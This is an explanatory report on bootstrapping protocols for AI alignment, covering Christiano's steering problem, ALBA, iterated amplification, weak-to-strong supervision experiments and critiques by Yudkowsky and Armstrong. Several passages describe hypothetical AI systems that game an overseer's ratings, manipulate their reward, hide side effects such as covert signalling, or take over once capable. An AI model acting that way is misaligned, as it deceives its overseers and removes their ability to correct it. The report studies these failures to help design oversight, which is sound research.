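# Bootstrapping protocols for AI alignment: using partial solutions to build stronger ones

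## What is a bootstrapping protocol for alignment?

A bootstrapping protocol for AI alignment is a procedure for getting very capable AI systems to do what people want, in stages. People start with a system that they can keep aligned by some imperfect method. They use it to help align a more capable system, which helps align the next, and continue until they have a method that works for the most capable systems anyone can build. Each move from one system to the next is a step. The first system is the one people have to align on their own, and the successor is the more capable system that a step has to align.

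An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its users or developers want. The term describes only the system's motives. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a Transformer article on plans to hand safety work to AI, points out that an aligned system may be too stupid to do what its user wants, or may run a huge phishing campaign because its user is a scammer. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose work this subject starts from, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a bad employee is not a poor picture of a misaligned system, but that we should imagine ten of them for every living person, in a world where machines do nearly all the important thinking.

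Developers care about bootstrapping because they doubt that people can judge the work of systems much smarter than people, and several expect to need AI help with it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Superalignment team, since dissolved, set a goal in 2023 of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Christiano had described the general scheme in 2014.

### The steering problem

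In Arbital's *The steering problem*, Christiano supposes that AI research has already succeeded in reproducing human abilities. The steering problem is whether programmers with black-box access to human-level abilities can write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities". Black-box access means that the programmers can use an ability but cannot count on knowing how it works inside.

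Christiano uses an imaginary person, Hugh, as the standard for black boxes. A black box that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability is Hugh-level if its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. Another black box might use reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system acts, occasionally receives a number called a reward, and learns to maximize its total reward. That box is Hugh-level if it would collect, on average, at least as much reward as Hugh would in its place.

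The program built from such boxes then has to be as useful as Hugh. Christiano defines this to mean that there is an efficient way to turn any project that could employ copies of Hugh into one that uses the program, without much more time, computation or human labour, and without significant new side effects. The limit on human labour matters because it rules out the easy solution of having people check everything the program does.

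Why should this be hard, if the abilities are already there? Christiano's example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. Its owners could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good. But what they want from a conference is complex and varied, and writing all of it down would take very long if it is possible at all. They could have the AI imitate successful organisers. Then it can never do better than the people it copies, and it will probably do worse, unless someone manages to tell it which of their habits matter and why. Or they could have it maximise the satisfaction of those attending, which requires measuring satisfaction. A thorough evaluation makes the conference much more expensive, and a superficial one gets them a conference optimised for superficial measures. (Picture a questionnaire at the exit and an AI that has worked out how much good cake does for the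 scores.)

More computing power does not obviously help. Christiano considers a box that can run any algorithm in a single step, and it is not clear how to solve the problem even with such a box.

The problem with measured satisfaction applies generally to systems that work for reward. Such a system is like an employee who works for pay without caring about the job. Someone has to judge the work, and alignment researchers call that judge the overseer. An overseer can be a person, a model, or people assisted by models. The term goes back to Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, where Hugh rates the actions of an artificial agent named Arthur. Christiano lists problems that arise when an overseer hands out rewards. The system does good work only where the overseer can verify quality. It maximises what the overseer evaluates, which nearly always differs from what the overseer wants. With enough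 freedom of action, it may also find a way to get the reward without doing the work.

People could also make every important decision themselves and use AI as a set of tools. Christiano thinks this is right while AI systems remain limited but will stop working later. He argues that a million people cannot follow the decisions of a billion machines, and that engineers cannot supervise each Google search. On hard problems, the overseer is like a physics undergraduate in charge of a team of world-class physicists. Christiano also expects that an organisation that insisted on human review anyway would lose out to competitors that dropped it.

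### The two pieces of the protocol

So the overseers need help, and machines are the obvious source. In the Arbital document's passage on bootstrapping, Christiano separates two cases. If people are dealing with machines much smarter, faster or more numerous than themselves, they could delegate the steering problem to those machines. Otherwise, they may get by with a weak solution, one that aligns systems well enough for some useful work but would fail for much more capable systems.

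Taken alone, the first case looks circular, since people would be asking machines they cannot steer to work out how to steer machines. What removes the circle (or at least stretches it into a spiral) is doing the easy case first. Christiano's protocol has two pieces:

1. Solve a weak version of the steering problem. The machine need not be as useful as a person, but people must get some useful work out of it "beyond what we could have done ourselves".
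2. Use the available machines to solve a stronger version. Repeat until the full problem is solved.

Christiano argues that with bootstrapping, nobody has to align vastly superhuman systems in one step. People only have to align machines somewhat smarter or faster than they are, and each generation of machines then does the same for the next. A method that could never work on vastly superhuman systems may therefore still be useful, because it might start the sequence. As examples, he mentions systems that work for reward under audit and systems that only answer questions or propose plans. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a similar argument. According to Transformer, he does not think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, but he hopes it can manage the "much easier" job of building a model that is as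 good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.

Christiano wrote that it was hard to say how this strategy would turn out and that, more than with the other approaches in the document, people would have to "play it by ear". He thought it was worth considering the difficulties in advance, partly because this might show whether a strong solution was necessary at all. He gave reasons to investigate bootstrapping but did not argue that small steps add up to a large one, so the passage is not evidence that bootstrapping works.

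It also assumes that Christiano's black boxes have abilities but no goals of their own, which may not be true of real systems. In the note that announced the document, also titled *The steering problem*, he conceded that developers might introduce unwanted goals while building human-level abilities, and that his question leaves this danger out. He soon became more hopeful about the question itself. In *The state of the steering problem*, a later review on Arbital, he found it "much easier than I anticipated", though he called his own solution for reinforcement learners dubious. From how easy the problem seemed, he inferred in a round-up titled *Recent AI safety work* that it must miss the hardest parts of AI safety.

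Many readers know the document from the abridged version that Christiano posted on LessWrong in November 2018, which leaves out the passage on bootstrapping. According to a closing note in that version, *The Steering Problem* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the original dates from 2014 and later posts supersede most of it. In 2014 Christiano thought that machines would probably not reproduce human abilities for some decades, so he was writing about systems he did not expect to be able to test soon.

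### Two forms of a step

"Use the available machines to solve a stronger version" can mean two different things, and much of the confusion about bootstrapping comes from treating them as the same.

In the judging form, a system helps to train and judge its successor directly. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, another of Christiano's pieces, describes an early version of this. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one slightly smarter again. In practice the overseer, Hugh, would rate the actions of the agent, Arthur, and would consult Arthur while deciding. As Arthur improves, his advice improves too, so he learns from a better-informed overseer. Christiano later developed the idea into a fuller scheme called ALBA.

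In the research form, the system looks for a better alignment method, which people (or other systems) then apply to the successor. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) is a recent example of this kind of research. Anthropic's model Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten categories of alignment failure, one category at a time. The research form can also be used to improve the judging form. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find good ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones.

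*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It separates "direct alignment work", which makes particular AI systems more aligned, from research, which it divides into empirical work (designing and running experiments) and conceptual work (working out what to aim for and how to measure it). Cotton-Barratt wants to track the three separately because they differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned system could do while carrying them out.

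A hypothetical example with three steps illustrates both forms. In the first step, a company trains a system, A, to write short computer programs. Its engineers can read all of a short program, so the ratings they give A are mostly right.

Its successor, B, writes programs of many thousands of lines, more than the engineers have time to read. So the company uses a step in the judging form, in which a hundred copies of A spend a day examining each program B hands in. They run the program, try to break it and list the passages that look wrong. The engineers go through the list and settle on a rating, which is B's reward. A is less capable than B, but it gets a day to examine what B wrote in a few minutes.

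The next system, C, designs whole networks of programs. The engineers plant flaws in a trial network to see whether copies of B will find them, and the copies miss most of the flaws that arise between programs. The old procedure is no longer reliable enough, so the company gives B a research job. B proposes forty new training methods and tries each of them on small models in which the engineers have planted faults. The engineers check the experiments, pick the method that removed the most faults, and train C with it. This is a step in the research form because B found the method used to train C and did not rate any of C's work.

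In the third step, the company combines the two by having some copies of C use the new method to judge the work of the next system, D, while others look for the method that D's successor will need.

Errors spread differently in the two forms. If A overlooks some kind of flaw, B earns reward for programs that contain it, and the damage starts with B. If B's research is wrong, the company may use a bad method on C and every later system, perhaps with more confidence than before.

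Bootstrapping alignment is different from bootstrapping capability. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems contributing to their own improvement, where improvement means greater capability. A company could run that loop for many generations, producing systems that are better and better at mathematics and programming, and never learn whether any of them tries to do what people want. An alignment protocol takes the more capable successor as given and aims to align it. The two processes overlap because the same agents that speed up capability research can also work on alignment. Anthropic gives this as its reason for automating alignment research, which it thinks must keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The capability loop is only partly closed so far. Sarma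 and colleagues report that AI writes most new code at several leading developers, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### What a sequence has to get right

Nothing in the story of A, B, C and D guarantees that D is aligned. For that the company needs four things.

The protocol works only if A, the starting system, is aligned well enough to make an honest attempt at listing flaws and capable enough to find some that the engineers would have missed.

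No step will be perfect, but a sequence can still work as long as errors stay bounded, so that small faults in A do not become larger ones in B and larger again in C. But this condition may not have a clear meaning. *ALBA*, a critique of Christiano's scheme of that name, argues that "aligned" cannot be defined apart from capacity, because a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances may not make sense in circumstances that a far more capable agent can bring about.

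The company also needs checks that work, or it will not know when to stop. In the story, the engineers discovered the limits of the judging procedure only because they had planted flaws themselves. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that alignment research is much easier to evaluate when people can test it by experiment or formal methods. He would automate that research first and use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. His plan is a small bootstrapping protocol, and it depends on the experimental and formal work being useful for the conceptual work.

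The last requirement is time, because planting flaws, repeating experiments and reading lists take days or months, during which a competitor may train the next system without these checks. Christiano's remark about organisations that drop human review also applies to the protocol. If the company sells C before its engineers have looked at B's forty experiments, it has a more capable system but has skipped the step.

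## How can each system train and judge the next?

In a judging step, a system helps rate its successor's behavior, and the successor learns from the ratings. Christiano worked out the most detailed protocol of this kind, in several versions between 2014 and 2018. All of them give the judge more time to make up for its lesser ability. For example, a system with a day to think and a thousand assistants may be able to judge a smarter system that has to answer in a second.

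### Hugh asks Arthur

In the simplest version, approval-directed bootstrapping (December 2014), Arthur takes whichever action Hugh would rate highest, and Hugh may consult Arthur about the rating. Christiano defines an action's rating as the one Hugh would give if Arthur did not take the action and Hugh were asked to rate it instead.

Suppose Arthur runs a company's computers and proposes to replace the backup program. Hugh cannot tell whether this is wise, so he asks another copy of Arthur what could go wrong. That copy's answer is also an action, so Hugh would rate it with the help of a third copy, whose answer he would rate with the help of a fourth. The definition makes this chain endless, but nobody has to carry it out. People ask the real Hugh about only some of Arthur's proposals and use his answers to train a model that predicts his judgments.

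At first, Arthur's advice is of little use, and Hugh's ratings are only as good as his unaided judgment. Christiano expected both to improve as training data accumulated, until they were limited by the available technology rather than by the overseer's intelligence.

This scheme is appealingly short but hard to analyse, because Arthur is always both the pupil and the teacher's adviser. Nothing guarantees that the teacher and adviser together remain more capable than the pupil.

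### ALBA, step by step

ALBA, which Christiano published in February 2016, separates the two roles. It uses sequences of fast agents (A¹, A², A³ and so on), which need few enough resources to run all the time, and slow overseers (B⁰, B¹, B² and so on), which need more resources and exist to train the fast agents. The first overseer, B⁰, is a human.

1. B⁰ trains A¹. The human gives feedback on A¹'s actions, and a learning algorithm produces an agent that does what the human approves of, only much faster. The training holds A¹ to a capacity c¹, low enough for the human to judge its work.
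2. People build B¹ out of A¹. B¹ could be a human with an hour to think and thousands of calls to A¹, or many copies of A¹ that divide a problem among themselves. It is slow, but it decides better than A¹ does.
3. B¹ takes over the human's job and trains A², at a higher capacity c². People build B² out of A², B² trains A³, and so on.

Amplification builds a slow, more capable system out of a fast one. Distillation trains a fast system to imitate a slow one or earn its approval. With distillation alone, each agent would be slightly worse than the one that trained it, so amplification has to more than make up for the loss.

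The Go program AlphaGo Zero improves by a similar alternation. A search procedure runs a neural network many times to find a better move than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to predict the move the search will pick. However, the rules of Go determine who won, and ALBA has no equivalent.

Christiano's argument that the agents stay aligned uses the phrase "aligned at capacity c". He later explained that such an agent tries to do what we want on every input, and has competence c. Two lemmas carry the argument:

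- **Bootstrapping lemma:** if Aⁿ is aligned at capacity cⁿ, then the overseer Bⁿ that people build from it is aligned at the higher capacity cⁿ⁺¹.
- **Oversight lemma:** if Bⁿ is aligned at capacity cⁿ⁺¹, then the agent Aⁿ⁺¹ that it trains is aligned at capacity cⁿ⁺¹.

The oversight and bootstrapping lemmas together give an induction. Assume that the human B⁰ is aligned at capacity c¹. Then A¹ is aligned at c¹ by the oversight lemma, and B¹ is aligned at c² by the bootstrapping lemma. Applying the oversight lemma again shows that A² is aligned at c², and repeating the two steps shows that Aⁿ is aligned at cⁿ for any n.

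Christiano proved neither lemma. When he restated the argument in 2017, he wrote that nobody had formalised its claims and that a complete formalisation might be impossible. He also noted that a small chance of failure at each stage might grow through the induction.

He calls the move from Bⁿ to Aⁿ⁺¹ the weakest. Bⁿ may judge almost every action correctly, but Aⁿ⁺¹ looks for the action with the highest rating, so it may find one that Bⁿ misjudges. Suppose Bⁿ badly overrates one action in a million. A person who checked a few thousand random actions would probably see nothing wrong, but an agent that searches ten million would find about ten bad actions with excellent ratings.

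The defence is that Bⁿ is more capable than Aⁿ⁺¹ and should see whatever Aⁿ⁺¹ can see, which is why ALBA limits capacity. But a more capable overseer can still lack a particular piece of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a persistent critic of the scheme, gives the example of an AI that has to write a program for solving Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can check that the program solves cubes, but it is far harder to check that it does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals.

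Christiano's answer has two parts. The overseer needs to see how the trained agent reached its action, which he calls informed oversight, perhaps because the agent shares its internal parameters with another system that explains the agent's reasoning. Developers also need ways to find the rare inputs on which an agent would behave badly, or to show that none exist. He considers both problems hard and unsolved, and told Yudkowsky that a proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him that he was doomed.

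Distillation might avoid the search for high ratings altogether if Aⁿ⁺¹ imitated what Bⁿ would do. Yudkowsky finds this the most interesting idea in the scheme, because an exact imitation of a decent person would have that person's decency and no hidden additional traits. But exact imitation is difficult, even for a smarter system. A human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano agrees that he cannot rely on perfect imitation, so the oversight lemma still depends on the two unsolved problems.

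### How far it goes and what it costs

An aligned system that is much weaker or more expensive than its rivals may not get used. In slides for a talk, Christiano (2017) said he aimed for aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work", and warned that otherwise there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. He called the approach bootstrapping reward functions and pointed to public code for ALBA. In March 2017, he argued that the scheme could match the best available model-free reinforcement learning agents, which learn which actions bring reward without planning in an explicit model of the world.

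He gives three conditions for matching them:

- Amplification can get past every level of capability short of the maximum. For each level there must be some agent below it whose amplified version is above it.
- Amplification keeps the order of agents. If one agent is at least as capable as another, so is its amplified version.
- Distillation loses nothing that the learning algorithm could have learned. If the overseer can do a task and the algorithm can learn it, the trained agent can do it.

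Suppose the agents in the sequence approach some level L, below what the learning algorithm could reach, but never pass it. By the first condition, some agent below L has an amplified version above L. The sequence eventually produces an agent at least as good as that one. By the second condition, amplifying this agent gives an overseer above L. By the third, distilling the overseer gives a fast agent above L, which contradicts the assumption that the sequence never passes L.

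This argument works well if capability is a single number. Christiano thinks of it as many abilities, so each of two agents can be better than the other at something. A sequence of agents might then approach L without ever matching the required agent in every ability. He says the argument rests on a "leaky abstraction".

For the cost, he gives a formula:

total overhead = (slowdown of training) + (overseer calls per agent call) × (cost of an overseer call relative to an agent call)

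The first term covers the extra training needed to learn the reward and to make the agent behave well in unfamiliar situations. His example is 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%, where training takes 10% longer, the overseer judges 0.01% of the agent's actions, and each judgment uses as many resources as 1000 actions.

The overhead depends heavily on how often the overseer has to judge. Christiano also mentions one call in a hundred as a possibility. With the other numbers unchanged, that makes the overhead 10% + 1% × 1000 = 1010%, so training takes about eleven times the resources it would need without oversight. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". Developers therefore can't just give the overseer more time whenever its judgments are poor.

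Training a whole sequence of agents also takes extra time when only the last one is wanted. If N agents each take equally long, training the sequence takes N times as long as training one agent. If each agent takes only 20% as long as the next, all the earlier ones together add 25% to the last agent's training time (20%, plus 4%, plus 0.8%, and so on).

Another way to reduce the work is to replace the sequence of agents with one agent, which learns from a reward that people compute with its help. This is the Hugh and Arthur setup again. Christiano thought this version was more practical and closer to how people train AI. But the agent might learn to manipulate its reward, and people can't increase its capacity in controlled stages. To prevent the manipulation, the human can sometimes judge without help or consult an older version of the agent, but both remedies bring back part of the sequence.

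Christiano gave the strategy a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for model-free reinforcement learning. His greatest technical doubt was whether trained agents would stay harmless in situations unlike their training. Other kinds of AI would need their own aligned versions, and he expected difficulty with systems that plan extensively using a model of the world.

### The experiment of 2018

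Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) first tested the scheme, by then called iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They trained a small neural network, X, to answer questions about five kinds of puzzle. They gave X no correct answers to the hard questions. Instead, X learned from a team of an expert, H, who can break a question into easier ones, and several copies of X, which answer them.

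One of the puzzles is to find where an item ends up when the same shuffle is applied k times to a set of up to 64 items, with k from 2 to 63. H can look up the result of a single shuffle. To find where an item lands after 12 shuffles, H asks X where it lands after 6, and then asks where an item in that position lands after another 6. For 13, H looks up one more shuffle at the end.

At the start X answers at random, so its help is useless. But H needs no help with two or three shuffles, and X soon learns to give those answers immediately. Once X can handle three shuffles, the team can handle up to seven. X then learns to handle seven, which brings the team to 15, and repeating the process brings the team to 31 and then 63.

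In the other puzzles, X had to work out the value of a variable from a long chain of definitions, add up the values of a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the shortest path through a network, or find a label attached to some point of a tree. The shortest-path puzzle is the most curious, because H gradually improves X's guesses instead of working out a path from scratch. H takes X's guess about the first stop, gets an alternative by asking X again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and throws out any that is not adjacent. If two remain, H uses X's estimates of distance to choose between them.

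H was a short, hand-written program rather than a human, but Christiano and colleagues still wanted to consult it as little as possible, since a real expert's time would be expensive. They trained a second network, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ then produced most of the training data for X. The copies of X that advised the team used an average of X's recent versions instead of its latest one, which seemed to make training more stable. This resembles the older adviser Christiano had suggested for the one-agent version.

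For comparison, they trained a network directly on correct answers. X learned all five puzzles almost as fast, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct examples, whereas training X required consulting H between 6,000 times (for the chains of definitions) and 24,000 times (for shortest paths). If experts have to supply the data, X's method needs far less of their work. This is because splitting up a problem is easier to learn than solving it, which could well be true of other tasks too.

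So the loop can be stable and practical even though X's teacher keeps changing and nobody supplies a score from outside. Christiano and colleagues state that their experiments don't show whether people can usefully split up real tasks. They list other simplifications too. X learned to predict the team's answers, whereas in many important uses it would probably have to maximise a reward learned from the team, which is where the weakest move in ALBA matters. The researchers also chose a mix of training questions that covered the subquestions H would ask. In a real application, the designers might start with only the questions that interest them, and would have to construct a mix that covers the subquestions too.

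The choice of puzzles limits the experiment in two further ways. H's rule for shuffles is a mathematical identity, so if X gets both halves right, the answer is right. Few questions about economic policy can be split into parts whose correct answers guarantee a correct whole. Also, Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy, and a small network that tracks shuffled items cannot show whether good intentions survive amplification. The experiment therefore supports the claims about capability and the resources required much more than it supports the two lemmas.

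### What came of iterated amplification

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the experiment, describes the idea as in its "very early stages". OpenAI had not yet put real people in the loop because of the complications involved, but it planned to do so and was working on more realistic problems. The non-profit Ought set out to gather evidence on the human side, including whether people who can delegate to equally able assistants can solve harder and harder problems without limit.

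*Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, described the scheme as "not very close" to completion. Two of the missing pieces, understanding what goes on inside neural networks and guaranteeing good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, were open problems for the whole field. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was still relatively optimistic, and thought that even if iterated amplification was not the answer, it probably shared subproblems with whatever was.

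Other researchers turned the idea into a family of proposals. The simplest is imitative amplification, which Evan Hubinger defines in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Hubinger's full proposal also has Amp(M) oversee M whenever the target of the imitation changes, because M might imitate well while still doing something unwanted internally. In debate, a closely related proposal, AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. There, a debater with a case to defend answers a subquestion, whereas in iterated amplification an independent copy with no stake in the larger question answers it.

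Researchers now use the term scalable oversight for methods like these, which help overseers judge work they could not judge alone. Some of these methods are already in use. To align an early system that has human-expert-level abilities, Anthropic says it might use human preference data, preference data that models generate by applying written principles, rewards for outcomes, and "present-day forms of scalable oversight". Models would thus help to judge other models, roughly as in ALBA. But Anthropic's main safeguard is repeated audits, and it does not rely on an argument that each system inherits the alignment of the one before. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith still calls the viability of scalable oversight "a key open question".

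Capability researchers also use loops in which models supply their own training signal. *RLSR* (2025), on reinforcement learning from a model's own reward, cites the 2018 experiment. The resemblance to iterated amplification can mislead, because in iterated amplification the human is the only source of the goal. X is supposed to learn what counts as a good answer from how the human combines the parts, so a loop without the human needs another source for the goal.

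### Is a whole made of aligned parts aligned?

Yudkowsky's main objection, from 2018, is to the bootstrapping lemma. He argued that aligned parts do not automatically make an aligned whole, so Christiano needs a further assumption, but Yudkowsky could not work out what it was.

Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows only English sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. He holds that the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the man does not. By the same reasoning, the man cannot express his own taste when the room orders from a restaurant. If thousands of decent people each carry out a few steps of a procedure that none of them understands, their decency has no effect on what the procedure does.

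In the version of amplification that Yudkowsky discussed with Christiano, each agent in the system works for one day and then stops. Yudkowsky imagines agents that know arithmetic and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use it, whereas a second derivative alone can be explained as acceleration. Inventing the method requires calculus, which no agent in the system has time to learn.

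So, he argues, either the system fails or it succeeds by running some larger program that its members follow blindly. That program might be an intelligent agent with its own aims. The members could not correct it even if they were free to depart from the rules, because they would not know whether it was using the method for good or ill.

Christiano replied that he does not argue from aligned parts to an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever will get a high rating, and "isn't a thing that magically happens". His plan is to build weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. The further assumption Yudkowsky was asking for is that combining the agents does not introduce this kind of search. Christiano accepts that if this assumption fails, aligned agents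 can together carry out a misaligned search, and then "we're back to square one".

Christiano thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether hard thinking can be divided into small pieces, each understood by the person or system doing it. He hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results, and then running the tests.

Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often far outperform individuals, and argue that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people because they can work one after another and have no office politics. They add that the team only has to be slightly better than a single copy to provide a useful lesson. But engineers in an organisation study for years and can discuss a problem for months, while the agents in Yudkowsky's example have one day. He is not sure that people of below-average intelligence who each lived for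 one day would ever invent the wheel. He objects much less to a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano. The force of Yudkowsky's example therefore depends on how small the pieces of work are. The 2018 experiment cannot settle the question, because the rule for dividing each puzzle was known in advance.

Yudkowsky also doubts that recursion can achieve what people do not know how to do directly. He argues that nobody gets an aeroplane by building birds, assembling the birds into platforms, and assembling those into larger platforms. Christiano compares alignment to encryption. A good encryption library takes a lot of work the first few times, but after that its users can turn up the security settings as computers get faster. He put the chance that alignment is a problem of this kind at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that it is not. Separately,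 Yudkowsky worries about the start of the sequence, because a system that can imitate people well enough to be useful may already be dangerous.

### Does "aligned" keep its meaning?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objects to the idea both lemmas depend on. In *ALBA*, his critique of the scheme, he considers a reward r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people have thought of. The human B⁰ trains A¹ with a first attempt at a reward, B¹ improves on it for A², and so on. If nobody deliberately looks for extreme cases, these rewards can at best get closer to r.

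Eventually some Aⁿ is powerful enough to take over, and it does so with its overseer's full agreement because the two have the same objective. It then changes the world into something r was never meant for and goes on maximising r, probably with disastrous results. No agent's goal has drifted. One can say that alignment failed at Aⁿ, at A¹, or even at the human, and Armstrong concludes that "aligned" has no definite meaning independent of an agent's capabilities.

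Christiano accepted that his abstractions were a likely place for the approach to break down, but thought that this objection fails if "aligned" means that an agent is trying its best to do what we want. If people can plainly see that maximising r would take control of their situation away from them, an overseer that gives its successor r as a goal has not done its best for them, however well r fits everyday life. The agent also does not need to know everything its users value. Christiano says that he could try his best to help an alien who shared none of his mental machinery, and that this would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

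This definition, which this report also uses, keeps its meaning as capacity grows, but it does not guarantee that an agent that tries to help in familiar situations will still try in unfamiliar ones. Christiano made the same point about systems that learn from labelled examples, which may "generalize catastrophically" in new situations, and Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection.

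Christiano and Armstrong still disagreed about whether this difficulty is separate from the problem of choosing rewards. Christiano would solve it separately, as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, because an agent trained on a perfect reward could fail in the same way. Armstrong does not think the two can be separated so cleanly, because a scheme like ALBA would have to correct a reward that is wrong in unfamiliar circumstances.

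Another participant in the discussion pointed out that ALBA is supposed to do just that. Each overseer is better than the last at foreseeing consequences, so its feedback should remain sensible in situations further and further from ordinary life, and the rewards need not stop at r. Armstrong said that this was roughly how he would use ALBA in practice, which is why he had called it good in practice and faulty in principle. Another reply identified a harder case. Christiano's test is whether people can plainly see that a reward conflicts with human interests, but in this case nobody notices the conflict until the consequences arrive.

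## What happens when a weaker model supervises a stronger one?

ALBA gives every overseer extra time and help to keep it more capable than the agent it trains. If the help is not enough, the overseer will be weaker than the agent and will make mistakes it cannot notice. The agent might learn those mistakes, or it might learn what the overseer was trying to teach. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested which happens by having small language models supervise large ones, and most later experiments follow their design.

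Researchers had a reason to hope that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels would outperform the weaker model, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. Before a language model is trained for a particular task, it is pretrained to predict huge amounts of text. A model that can write complicated code after pretraining probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the labels only have to train the model to use that representation, not teach it what good code is, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

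### The experiment of 2023

For each task, Burns and colleagues trained three models:

1. They trained a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor, and it then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. They trained a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

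The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. A PGR of 100% means the student reached the ceiling despite its supervisor's mistakes.

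The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot responses people preferred. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's responses during training, but Burns and colleagues did not train a chatbot with theirs.

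Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tests, the PGR was above 20% even with tiny supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. With the same supervisor, larger chess students recovered less of the gap. Results were worst in reward modelling, where the PGR was about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even for models of similar size.

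The poor result on reward modelling matters most here because a reward model serves as the overseer in steps that involve judging. A company that trained its next reward model under a weaker model's supervision would lose most of what the stronger model could contribute.

Burns and colleagues then added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for keeping its own answers instead of copying the supervisor's. In effect, the student trains towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own prediction rounded to 0% or 100%. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to 100%. With equal weights, the student's target is 65% instead of the supervisor's 30%, so training lowers its probability of "yes" but does not change its answer to "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence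 loss raised the median PGR on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for small students.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues got better results by first training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, both good and bad, without showing it any ratings. This improved the PGR by roughly 10–20%, but most of the gap remained. None of their methods worked in every setting, and they presented the methods as proofs of concept.

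### Passing supervision through models of intermediate size

Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, citing Christiano's posts among others as the source of the idea. They arranged four models by size and trained only the smallest, M1, on true labels. M1 then labelled examples to train the somewhat larger M2, M2 labelled examples for M3, and M3 labelled examples for the largest, M4. For comparison, they also trained the largest model directly on M1's labels.

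In chess, the chain clearly helped. As the gap in size between supervisor and student grew, the students' accuracy levelled off under direct supervision but kept rising with the chain. The largest students gained the most.

Several short steps can work better than one long jump, as some invented numbers show. Suppose M1 solves 20% of the puzzles and the ceilings of the next three models are 40%, 60% and 80%. If a long jump recovers only 10% of the gap, M1 can bring M4 directly to 26%. If each short jump recovers 50%, M2 reaches 30%, M3 reaches 45% and M4 reaches 62.5%. But if the long jump had recovered 75%, direct supervision would have brought M4 to 65%, making the chain unnecessary.

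Something like this may explain why, in preliminary experiments, the chain improved results only slightly on the language tests and not at all in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues conjecture that the chain helped more in chess because PGR fell there as the gap between models widened, while on the other tasks it stayed about the same or even rose. The invented example also favours chains by assuming that M2 teaches as well as any other model with the same score. Some of M2's remaining mistakes came from M1, and a larger model may learn them too.

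This chain is simpler than ALBA because it has no amplification. M2 labels M3's examples on its own, without extra time or helpers, and any improvement comes from what the larger model learned in pretraining. The chain therefore tests whether supervision still works when passed from one model to the next, but provides little evidence on whether a team of weak models could judge better than one. It also leaves open how many steps would be best, and whether models degrade when each trains on the output of the last, which Burns and colleagues suggest as a question for future work.

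### Why a student can surpass its teacher

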